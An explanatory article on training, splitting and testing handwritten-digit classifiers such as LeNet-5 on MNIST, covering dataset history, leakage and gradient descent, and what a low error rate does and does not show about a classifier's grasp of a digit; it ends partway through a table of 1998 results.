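# Training, tuning and testing a digit classifier, and what its score shows about what it knows

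## The digit task and the question of what a classifier knows

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. The builders collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the known ones. They then count its mistakes on other examples that were not used in training. Recognising handwritten digits is the standard teaching example. The program receives a small picture of one digit and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. A program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes is called a classifier.

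Digit recognition had commercial uses before it became a classroom exercise. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that was already reading millions of bank cheques, and compares a range of learning methods on a shared collection of digit images called MNIST. Researchers went on using MNIST for decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the field now considers the benchmark essentially solved, with current methods reaching about 99.87 percent accuracy, or thirteen mistakes in ten thousand images.

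A program with that score may know what a 3 is, but "knows what a 3 is" can mean at least three things, and the score is much better evidence for one of them than for the others.

### What goes in and what comes out

The standard version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, in greyscale. *Coupled VAE* (2019), one of the many papers that use the set, describes each pixel's darkness as a whole number from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink. The digit fits into a 20 by 20 box, and its centre of mass is at the middle of the image, so there is normally a blank margin around it.

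The classifier's input is therefore only 784 numbers in a fixed order. It does not include the order of the pen strokes, the neighbouring digits on the form, or the sum of money the digit belonged to. Some designs do not even use the arrangement of the pixels. LeCun and colleagues point out that a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, trains just as well if the pixels of every image are rearranged in the same arbitrary way, although a person would see only speckle.

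The classifier has ten output labels, one for each digit, and none for "not a digit", so it still returns a digit when given an image of a letter B or a coffee stain.

### The terms, with a digit for each

An example is an image of a handwritten digit together with its label, such as "3". A model is a rule that turns images into labels using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically.

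The simplest model that LeCun and colleagues tried, a linear classifier, has few enough parts to describe in full. For each of the ten digits it has one weight per pixel and one constant. The score of an image for the digit 3 is

$$s_3 = b_3 + w_{3,1}x_1 + w_{3,2}x_2 + \dots + w_{3,784}x_{784},$$

where the $x$'s are the pixel values, the $w$'s are the weights for 3 and $b_3$ is the constant. There are nine more sums like it, and the digit with the highest score becomes the label. One would expect a negative weight for 3 on pixels at the far left of the figure, because ink there tends to close the loops and turn a 3 into an 8. Ten digits with 785 numbers each make 7,850 parameters. This model mislabelled 12 percent of the test images. LeNet-5, the paper's main neural network (a model that passes its input through several layers of such sums, with a simple curved function between them), has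 about 60,000 parameters and got the figure down to 0.95 percent.

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts. Examples are the number of layers, which is seven in LeNet-5, and the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters.

Training tries to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels and differs from a count of mistakes. Suppose an image of a 3 gets a score of 5.1 for "3" and 5.0 for "8". The classifier labels it correctly, but with the usual choices of loss the image still adds a fair amount to the total because the scores are so close. That amount shrinks as the score for "3" rises further above the score for "8". Training uses the loss because a slight change to one weight usually changes no labels, so the count of mistakes rarely shows whether the change helped. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine learning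 textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, add that even for linear rules, finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it.

The error rate is the plain count, as a share. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ examples, each with an image $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, it is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \neq y_i\},$$

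where the term after the sum sign is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. When LeNet-5 trained on extra, artificially distorted copies of the training images as well, it mislabelled 82 of the 10,000 test images, so its error rate was 0.82 percent.

Those 10,000 images matter only as a sample of the source they came from. That source is called the data distribution, and it is described by how probable each possible pair of image and label is. For MNIST, the source includes the people who wrote the digits, their pens, the scanner and the resizing. No one can write such a distribution down. Hardt and Recht suggest that producing a probability density over all images labelled "cat" is no easier than recognising cats. The same goes for 3s. But people can draw samples and use the error rate on the sample to estimate the probability $R(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y)$ that the classifier mislabels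 a fresh image from the same source.

The estimate assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution, like a slip pulled from a well-shuffled heap of digits by countless writers. MNIST meets this assumption only roughly. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the test images back to their writers and found that 48 Census Bureau employees had written 4,999 of them. Two 3s by the same writer look more alike than two 3s by different writers, so a second 3 from the same employee adds less information than a 3 from someone new.

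### The order of work

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect images of digits and attach a label to each.
2. Split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Fit the parameters by making the loss on the training set small.
4. Tune the hyperparameters by comparing error rates on the validation set.
5. Test the finished classifier by measuring its error rate on the test set.

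MNIST comes in two parts, so anyone who wants a validation set has to take it out of the 60,000 training images.

The data are kept so separate because it is easy to do well on the training set. A program that stored all 60,000 training images and looked each one up would make hardly any mistakes on them, but it could not classify a new one. LeCun and colleagues say that performance on the training set is of little practical interest and that the error rate in actual use is what matters.

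The division is settled enough to appear in European Union law. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", validation data as data for tuning its "non-learnable parameters" and its learning process, and testing data as data for independently evaluating the system before it goes on the market. Engineers call the non-learnable parameters hyperparameters.

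### Three things "it knows what a 3 is" could mean

Somebody who says that a classifier knows what a 3 is might be making any of these claims:

1. It labels 3s correctly on images like those it was trained on.
2. It labels 3s correctly wherever a competent reader would.
3. It has a representation of what makes something a 3, and uses it.

The procedure measures the first directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the score to be a sound estimate of the error on new images from the same source: the test images must have had no influence on the classifier, they must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. The overall error rate averages over ten digits and can hide a weakness on one of them, so measuring how well the classifier recognizes 3s requires scoring the 3s separately. It also requires counting the other digits that the classifier calls 3, because a program that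 answered "3" to everything would get every 3 right.

To say that a classifier can read 3s wherever a competent reader would is a far larger claim. People recognise a 3 in chalk on a blackboard, in brass on a front door, tilted, or in the handwriting of a country they have never visited. By this standard, a mistake counts against the classifier only if a competent reader would have read the digit correctly. LeCun and colleagues printed all 82 of LeNet-5's mistakes. Some of the digits were ambiguous, and nobody should hold those against the network. Several others were perfectly legible to people but written in a style that was too rare in the training set. Those count as failures, even though they barely change the score.

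It is also hard to say where the full range of 3s ends. LeCun and colleagues met this problem when their software cut strings of handwriting into single characters, since competent readers might well disagree about whether the right half of a severed 8 counts as a 3. Donald Knuth had proposed describing letterforms by the settings of a large number of parameters (chosen by a designer, not adjusted by training). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied around 1982, in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, that no such set can capture the essence of a category. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, later used the term "categorical sameness" for what the instances of one letter have in common across all its styles. These difficulties make it doubtful that any fixed collection of images covers all the 3s there are, though they don't prove that a trained network must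 fail on unfamiliar ones. Without an agreed population, there is nothing definite to draw a test sample from.

The claim about representation concerns the inside of the classifier. A representation here is an internal state that both carries information about something and is used by the system to produce its output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and separates four properties that an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is useful for the task, it is in a format that later stages can work with, and later stages actually use it. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. Similarly, the 784 pixel values contain all the information the classifier will ever get about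 the digit, but nobody would say that a grid of pixels has the concept of a 3.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong. Harding was writing about language models but meant the account to cover neural networks widely, and it extends to digit classifiers fairly easily. Suppose some pattern of activity inside a network stands for "open on the left", and the network uses it to tell 3s from 8s. If a smudged 8 triggers that pattern and the network labels it 3, the misrepresentation explains the mistake. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Machine-learning papers use the term more loosely, often for any internal state of a network, which makes it trivially true that every digit classifier has representations.

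Philosophers have long disagreed about what a concept is. On one view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. On the rival view, now standard in cognitive science according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a concept is a mental representation that produces this ability. Someone who holds the ability view will think that a classifier that recognizes as wide a range of 3s as a person does has most of the concept of 3, though the digit task doesn't involve drawing inferences about 3s, such as that one more makes 4. Someone who holds the representation view will want to look inside the classifier for a representation of 3. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a difficulty for this second view by pointing out that it can make perfect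 sense to say a chess computer thinks it is good to bring its queen out early, even when nothing in the program represents that thought.

Either of the two larger claims can be true without the other. A network might represent the shape of a 3 and use it, yet fail on chalk digits because its early layers only handle dark ink on a pale background. So failure on unfamiliar images does not show that the representation is missing. A low error rate on MNIST does not settle either claim, and evidence for them has to come from different images or from the network's internal workings.

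The answer can also fall between yes and no. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a paper about how human minds acquire concepts, argues that possessing a concept is a matter of degree, and that seems right for digit classifiers too. A network could read most chalk 3s but few brass ones, or use a feature of the shape for some images and something cruder for the rest.

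## Collecting the digits and splitting them

A small change turns a program that looks up stored images into a working classifier. Instead of searching for an exact copy of a new image, the program finds the stored image whose pixel values differ least from it and returns that image's label. Engineers call this a nearest-neighbour classifier. It makes no mistakes on its own training set, because the stored image closest to any training image is that image itself. (Two identical images with different labels would be the only exception.)

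A nearest-neighbor classifier's error rate on new images depends on the data. Hardt and Recht report that a team at the Stanford Research Institute measured an error rate of 47.5 percent on a collection of handwritten capitals and digits from around 1960. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues got 5.0 percent with a version in which the few nearest images vote. The difference is unsurprising, since the older collection had 36 classes and far fewer examples, but no one could have predicted it from a training error rate of zero.

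*Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, points out that looking up answers would be good enough if the training data contained every value the system would ever be given. There are too many possible images for that. Even at 12 by 12 pixels in pure black and white, there are $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Most look like static, but those a person would read as a 3 still far outnumber what anyone could collect.

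### Highleyman's punch cards

Early researchers in pattern recognition often tested a classifier on the same examples they had used to design it. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook that calls this a mistake and links it to the very small datasets of the time. They trace the practice of testing on separate examples to a set of characters made at Bell Labs. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky designed a scanner there in 1959 so that they could compare recognition methods before anyone built a machine around one of them. They collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all, and stored the scans on punch cards.

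Woody Bledsoe seems to have been the first to split the data. Highleyman and Kamentsky had tested a method he invented and reported that they could not reproduce its results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed the cards to Sandia Labs. Bledsoe then used 40 of the writers for training and the other 10 for testing, which Hardt and Recht think may be the first use of a train-test split. The error rate was about 60 percent. Bledsoe blamed the small size of the collection and guessed that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same 40 and 10 writers and got an error rate of 41.7 percent. Both systems were tested on the same ten people's characters, so it was fair to call Chow's the better one on that task.

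Highleyman contributed the data and the theory. Hardt and Recht credit Highleyman with the first formal study of train-test splits, and Highleyman (1962) published *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* on the subject in the Bell Labs journal. By then, researchers already normally tested a machine on different patterns from those used to design it, and took the share it got wrong as its probability of error. Highleyman asked whether this was the best estimate, how good it was, and how it improved as the sample grew, then calculated confidence intervals for other people's published results.

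Highleyman also offered a copy of the characters to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. Hardt and Recht estimate that there may have been fewer than twenty copies in all. *Document Systems Analysis* (Nagy, 2010), a talk on the history of document test data, mentions over 50 requests by August 1967 for a set of "50 alphabets" that is almost certainly the same one. By either count the community was small by later standards, but its members could now compare results on the same characters.

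### Census workers and high-school students

The digits in MNIST come from a test described in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992). The US Census Bureau had been hearing for decades that machines would soon read handwriting. Together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it invited companies and research groups to show that their systems could read single characters. The organisers first sent out a disc of labelled characters for training, known as SD3, and later a disc of unlabelled ones for testing, known as TD1. The SD3 forms came from permanent Census field workers. The Bureau asked 3,400 of them to fill in a form, and 2,100 did. The TD1 forms came from 500 high-school students, who filled them in during a mathematics or science class.

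Most participants had training errors below 0.5 percent, but about half of the systems had error rates above 5 percent on the test digits. A person who labelled the first 10,000 test digits, at about two a second, got 1.57 percent wrong, so illegible handwriting accounts for only part of the machines' errors.

Most participants remarked that the students' characters looked different from the training characters and were harder to read. For example, the students wrote far more sevens with a bar through the stem, in the European style. Kodak submitted two versions of its system that differed only in whether the training data included extra crossed sevens. Adding them lowered the error rate from 4.7 to 4.1 percent.

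NIST's Patrick Grother then measured the difference between the two sources directly. The study took the digits of 500 writers from each source and divided each group into ten blocks of 50 writers. A relative of the nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450 writers from one group and then labelled digits by writers it had not trained on, from the same group or the other one. These are the average error rates, with the standard deviation over the blocks:

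| Training digits | Tested on Census workers (SD3) | Tested on students (TD1) |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers (SD3) | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| Students (TD1) | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |

A classifier trained on digits written by Census workers made four times as many mistakes on digits written by teenage students as on those written by other Census workers. Its 1.7 percent error rate, measured on writers who were all new to the classifier, was a sound estimate for Census workers but far too low for the students.

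A classifier trained on students, unlike one trained on Census workers, did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that the student digits contain the range of the Census digits and more, which slightly overstates the result. Training on other Census workers instead of students halved the error rate on Census workers, from 3.5 to 1.7 percent, so the Census digits must have shared something that was less well represented in the students' digits.

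The gap may come partly from the writers and partly from the software. Census workers who bothered to return a form to their employer probably wrote more carefully than students who had no choice. But the two sets of forms also went through different versions of the segmenter, the program that cuts each digit out of a form so it can be classified. The version used for SD3, the Census workers' set, was older and often failed on digits that touched or overlapped. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on each set of 500 forms, it extracted 53,449, a loss of about 18 percent, while the newer version extracted 58,646 from the students' forms, a loss of about 10 percent. If the lost digits were mostly untidy, SD3 may look clean partly because the older segmenter left them out.

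Grother's results for letters add to the doubt. With capitals, each group's classifier had a lower error rate on its own group than on the other (14.2 against 19.4 percent for the Census workers' classifier, 16.5 against 19.3 for the students'). Neither group's letters were clearly harder, though one would expect the students' letters to be harder if they were simply careless writers. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the explanation by writers "has not been proven", and they propose segmenting the SD3 forms again with the newer program. Whatever the cause, the data distribution depends on the segmenter as well as the writers, so a test on SD3 covers only digits by people who returned the form, in handwriting that an old segmenter could handle.

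### How MNIST mixed the two sources

LeCun and colleagues wanted to compare learning methods, and NIST's split made that harder. A method might do badly because it learned poorly, or because it learned Census workers' handwriting well and was then tested on students' handwriting. They argued that a sensible conclusion should not depend on which part of the complete collection is used for training and which for testing, so they mixed the sources.

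The students' digits were in scrambled order, but a record of who had written each one existed, and LeCun and colleagues used it to put each writer's digits back together. Digits by the first 250 students went into the new training set and digits by the other 250 into the new test set, nearly 30,000 images on each side. They then filled up both sets with Census workers' digits, starting from the first image in SD3 for the training set and from image number 35,000 for the test set, until each had 60,000. Only 10,000 of the test images went into general use. (Yadav and Bottou later reconstructed the other 50,000.)

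Yadav and Bottou matched MNIST to the original files and found that the training set has 29,050 digits by students and 30,950 by Census workers, while the usual test set has 5,001 and 4,999. The two sets therefore have nearly the same mixture, but no writer appears in both. The students were divided into two groups of 250, one for each set. The Census workers don't overlap either, because their file keeps each writer's digits together and the training images stop about 4,000 places before the test images begin. Dozens of people wrote the digits in that gap.

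NIST's original split tested how well a classifier trained on Census workers' digits reads students' digits. MNIST tests how well a classifier reads new writers from the same half-and-half mixture it was trained on. The MNIST test is better for comparing learning methods and much closer to the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but it is also easier. Yadav and Bottou note that the Census half of the test set is so clean that it contributes little to the total error, so most mistakes on the MNIST test are on students' digits.

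The original split may have been more useful for somebody who wants to read real forms. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. Neither group included elderly retired people, or people who had learned to write digits in Cairo and never used a US form, and a half-and-half mixture of the two groups does not represent them. The conference organisers' one recommendation for anyone thinking of buying a system was to test it on "your own application-specific data".

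### Size, balance and the unit of the split

Every image held out for testing is one fewer to train on. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 images and concluded that even more training images would improve its accuracy. But a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. By the formula that Yadav and Bottou use, an error rate of 1 percent measured on 10,000 images is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way. On 1,000 images the uncertainty would be about 0.6 points, too much to tell a good digit classifier from a very good one.

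There is no agreed ratio for splitting data between training and testing. Highleyman concluded that the test share should never be smaller than the training share and should sometimes be a good deal larger. *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) notes that there is still no clear guidance and derives a ratio of $\sqrt{p}:1$ in favour of training, where $p$ is the number of parameters a linear regression model needs to describe the data well. With 36 parameters the ratio is 6 to 1, the same as MNIST's, and with 100 it is 10 to 1. By Highleyman's rule, both leave far too little test data. Joseph's formula doesn't settle the ratio for digits either, because linear regression is very different from a neural network with 60,000 parameters. With a collection as large as MNIST, it makes more sense to work out how many test images a useful answer needs, hold out that many, and train on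 the rest.

The classes also need attention, because digits don't turn up equally often. An older collection of digits from the US postal service has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. According to Stanford University, the training images include 1,194 zeros but only 542 eights, and the test images include 359 zeros but only 147 sevens. One extra mistake on a seven raises the error rate for sevens by 0.7 percentage points and the overall error rate by only 0.05. The overall figure is a weighted average,

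$$R(f) = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\,R_d(f),$$

where $P(d)$ is how often digit $d$ occurs and $R_d(f)$ is the share of images of that digit that the classifier gets wrong. If zeros are common and easy, they pull the average down. That is fine as long as zeros will be just as common in use. If they won't, the builders can put the expected frequencies into the sum and work out the average again, provided they have enough images of each digit to measure every $R_d$. Highleyman treated the cases of known and unknown class frequencies separately for a similar reason, since they call for different tests. A common precaution is to draw the same share of each digit for the test set, which prevents a rare digit from ending up almost entirely on one side by bad luck.

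The most important choice in splitting the data is often which images to keep together. In a random split, each image goes into training or testing by chance. In a split by writer, all of one person's digits stay on the same side, as Bledsoe, Grother and the makers of MNIST arranged. In a split by date, everything up to a certain day goes into training and everything after it into testing.

The right split depends on where the classifier will be used. A census form usually comes from someone whose handwriting the system has not been trained on, so a test for that job should use new writers. A bank that reads cheques from the same customers every month could reasonably put the same people in both the training and test sets, because it will have old examples of their handwriting when the new cheques arrive. A split by date would be even better for the bank, because its classifier will always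 read cheques written after its training ended, when the printed form or the scanner may have changed. A random split would let it train on cheques written later than the ones it is tested on.

### Leakage

Holding images out does no good if information about them gets into the training anyway. This is called leakage, and it usually makes the test error rate too low. It can happen in several ways, even to people who have carefully kept a separate test set.

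In the simplest case, the training set contains a copy of a test image, so the classifier can get that image right from memory. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which someone appends a copy of a whole database to itself before splitting it. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then reach perfect recognition, because every test image would have a copy in the training set. Yadav and Bottou found three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection. Only one was in the part that MNIST uses, and MNIST's makers had already removed it.

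Having the same writer in both the training and test sets is a milder form of the same problem. The Census workers in Grother's study contributed about 107 digits each, so roughly eleven 3s per person. If someone had divided these images at random in MNIST's proportion of six to one, a typical test 3 would have had eight or nine 3s by the same hand in the training set. They would share its slant, pen thickness and perhaps a flattened top, without being copies. A nearest-neighbour classifier would benefit a lot, since it needs only one of them to be the closest match. The resulting error rate would be a fair estimate for people whose handwriting is in the training set, but too low for anyone else. So whether a shared writer counts as leakage depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

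Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set, and this is harder to spot because it happens before anyone trains a classifier. A step that treats each image alone, such as shrinking a digit to fit a 20 by 20 box, can safely come before or after the split. The risk comes from steps that use the whole collection. Grother's study described each digit by 48 numbers instead of its full grid of pixels. To find such numbers, a program subtracts the average image and then finds the patterns of ink in which the images differ most from one another. If it computes the average and the patterns from all the images, the test images affect the numbers the classifier receives. Splitting first, computing the average and the patterns from the training set alone, and applying them unchanged to the test set prevents this.

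With tens of thousands of digits and no labels used in the preprocessing, this kind of mistake would probably change the score very little. It is far more serious when the preprocessing uses labels. Suppose a researcher has 50 images and 5,000 candidate measurements, and keeps the 20 measurements that best match the labels across all 50 images. Some will match by chance, in the test images as well as the training images, so a classifier built on them will score well on the test set even if the measurements are worthless.

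It also matters that the training and test digits are processed in the same way. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. A classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set, which contains the error. Its score drops because the training and test digits are centred differently, even though no test information has leaked into training.

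Researchers in other sciences often adopt these methods without the decades of scrutiny that digit recognition has had. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reviews by specialists who had found leakage in their own fields' literature. The published survey lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and a later update of their online list raises this to 648 papers in 30 fields. Their definition of leakage is broad and includes test sets drawn from the wrong population. The list contains only papers that somebody went back and checked, so it can't show how common leakage is in science as a whole.

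Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed a set of studies on predicting civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, by a wide margin. In one of the studies, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

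## Fitting the classifier to the training set

Once the digits are split, the builders need good values for the parameters. The linear classifier is the easiest place to see how training finds them. As described earlier, its score for each label $k$ is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_{k,i}\,x_i .$$

Before training, the weights are zero or small random numbers, so the ten scores are nearly equal and the label is little better than a guess. Training improves the weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the loss.

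### From scores to a loss

A score of 5.1 means nothing by itself, since what matters is how far it lies above or below the other nine. The softmax function turns the ten scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}} .$$

People usually call these numbers probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that labels given 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten.

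The usual loss for a classifier of this kind is the cross-entropy. For one image whose correct label is $y$, it is

$$L = -\ln p_y = \ln \sum_{j} e^{s_j - s_y},$$

and the loss on the training set is the average over its images. A classifier that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Take the 3 from earlier, with a score of 5.1 for "3" and 5.0 for "8". If the other eight scores are far lower, its probability of being a 3 is about 0.52 and its loss is 0.64, even though the label is right.

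Cross-entropy never reaches zero. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) points out that a classifier that already gets every training image right can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger.

### One step of gradient descent

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

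$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose there are only three labels, and an image of a 3 gets a score of 2 for "8", 1 for "3" and 0 for "5". The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier wrongly outputs "8", and the loss is $-\ln 0.245$, or 1.41.

The slopes for the scores are easy to find because the loss equals $\ln\sum_j e^{s_j} - s_y$. The slope of the logarithm with respect to $s_k$ is just $p_k$, and the subtracted score contributes $-1$ for the correct label and nothing for the others. For a wrong label the slope is therefore its probability, and for the correct label it is the probability minus 1. Each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the slope for a weight is the slope for its score times the value of its pixel. If the builders rescale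 the pixels so that full ink counts as 1, then at a learning rate of 0.1 the weights of one fully inked pixel change like this:

| Label | Score | Probability | Slope for the score | Change in the pixel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | −0.0665 |
| "3" (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | +0.0755 |
| "5" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.0090 |

Ink at this spot now counts more towards "3" and less towards "8". The weights of a blank pixel don't change, because its value of 0 contributed nothing to the scores. The three constants change by the same amounts as the weights of a fully inked pixel.

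If the image had only this one inked pixel, the new scores would be 1.87, 1.15 and −0.02. The classifier would still answer "8", but the loss would fall to 1.21. A real digit has many inked pixels, and their effects on the scores add up. With a hundred of them, the same step would raise the score for "3" by 7.6 and lower the score for "8" by 6.7. That would correct this image but probably make the classifier get several others wrong, so builders use smaller learning rates, average the gradient over many images, or both.

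Averaging over all 60,000 images before every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent uses a single image or a small batch for each step. LeCun and colleagues explain that the parameters then fluctuate around an average path, but usually reach good values considerably faster when the training set is large and repetitive. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses batches of 120 images, which gives 500 steps in one pass through the training set.

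In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine with 400 photosensors that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It computed a linear function of the pixels and corrected its weights whenever it misclassified an image, which Hardt and Recht describe as a case of stochastic gradient descent. A theorem proved soon afterwards states that if some linear function can classify a sequence of images perfectly, the Perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes before it gets them all right.

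MNIST does not meet that condition. A perfect linear classifier would have to give every 3 a higher score for "3" than for "8", and every 8 the reverse. The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a single linear function would separate all the 3s from all the 8s. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2025) tested all 45 pairs of digits in the training set and found seven that no linear function can separate, including 3 and 8. So a linear classifier will make mistakes on its own training set however long it trains. A model underfits when it is too limited to capture the pattern in its training data.

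### The layers of LeNet-5

LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which means that its early layers pass small filters over the image. Each filter has 25 weights and one constant, which the network uses to compute a weighted sum for every patch of 5 by 5 pixels. An S-shaped function then squashes each sum into a fixed range. The results form a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as the end of a stroke or an edge at a certain angle.

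Sharing the weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. The first layer has six filters and produces 4,704 values from an input of 32 by 32 pixels (the usual image with an extra blank border). If each value had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 4.8 million parameters; with sharing, it has 156. Sharing also builds in the designers' knowledge that a detector for stroke ends is useful in every part of the picture. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, its feature map moves too but otherwise stays the same.

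A subsampling layer follows each of the first two sets of filters. It averages blocks of 2 by 2 values, which halves the width and height of the map. LeCun and colleagues justify this with the digit 7. An image is a 7 if it has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The exact position of each feature is irrelevant and even harmful, because it varies from one 7 to the next.

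| Layer | Operation | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 by 5 filters | 6 maps, 28 by 28 | 156 |
| 2 | Subsampling | 6 maps, 14 by 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 by 5 filters over several maps at once | 16 maps, 10 by 10 | 1,516 |
| 4 | Subsampling | 16 maps, 5 by 5 | 32 |
| 5 | Full connection | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| 6 | Full connection | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| 7 | Distance to ten fixed patterns | 10 numbers | set by hand |

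The network has exactly 60,000 parameters, and 97 percent of them are in layers 5 and 6, where every unit receives every value from the layer before. In layer 3, most maps receive input from only some of the six maps in the layer before. Because their inputs differ, training has to make them detect different features.

The last layer is unusual in that it compares the 84 numbers from layer 6 with stylised pictures of each character, which the designers drew on a grid of 7 by 12 squares. The network returns the digit whose picture is closest. The loss measures the distance to the correct picture, so training in effect pushes layer 6 to produce a neat printed 3 whenever the input is a handwritten 3. LeCun and colleagues say that this is not particularly useful for single digits. They designed it for whole lines of text, where giving a capital O and a zero similar pictures helps a later program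 choose between them from the context. The networks of An and colleagues use cross-entropy loss instead, as classifiers now generally do.

### Backpropagation

A weight in the first layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it, so its slope is harder to find than in the linear classifier. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward sweep. The program first runs the image through the network and keeps the intermediate values. It then starts from the slopes for the scores and works back one layer at a time. If a unit with output $h_j$ feeds into the scores through weights $w_{k,j}$, the slope for that unit is

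$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_k w_{k,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}.$$

Suppose such a unit in the three-label example has a weight of 0.5 towards "8", −0.2 towards "3" and 0.1 towards "5". Its slope is $0.5 \times 0.665 + (-0.2) \times (-0.755) + 0.1 \times 0.090$, or about 0.49, so the loss would fall if the unit's output were lower for this image. Multiplying 0.49 by the slope of the unit's squashing function, and then by each of the unit's inputs, gives the slopes for the weights that feed into it. The program then repeats the calculation for the layer below. For a shared filter, it adds up the slopes from every position where the filter applies. LeNet-5's first layer has 784 such positions.

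The idea was already in the control theory literature of the early 1960s, according to LeCun and colleagues, but it did not succeed on difficult practical tasks until the mid-1980s. One obstacle had been the fear of local minima, settings where every small step makes the loss worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. In practice, local minima caused little trouble, and in 1998 nobody could fully explain why.

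Training LeNet-5 took 20 passes through the training set, which ran for two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. The learning rate started at 0.0005 and fell in stages to 0.00001. The test error rate settled at 0.95 percent after about ten passes, while the training error rate kept falling to 0.35 percent, or about 210 of the 60,000 training images. The later passes improved the fit to the training set without changing the error rate on new digits.

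To find out whether more data would help, LeCun and colleagues made 540,000 extra training images by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. The test error rate fell to 0.8 percent (the 82 mistakes mentioned earlier). They did not train for longer, so they used each image only about twice. Distorting images is another way to put human knowledge into a classifier, since someone has to know that a slanted 3 is still a 3. The method fails if the distortion changes the correct label, as turning a 6 upside down would. An and colleagues also rotated their training digits, but by no more than 20 degrees.

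### Rivals in 1998 and results since

LeCun and colleagues tested many other methods on the same images. Four of them, compared here with LeNet-5, use the training set in very different ways. The multiplication counts are approximate, and all results are for training without added distortions.

| Method | What it stores | Multiplications per new image | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 parameters | 8,000 | 12% |
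| Nearest neighbour | All 60,000 training images | 24 million | 5.0% |
| One hidden layer of 300 units | 238,510 parameters | 238,000 | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine | Selected training images, with a weight for each | 14 million | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 parameters | 400,000 | 0.95% |

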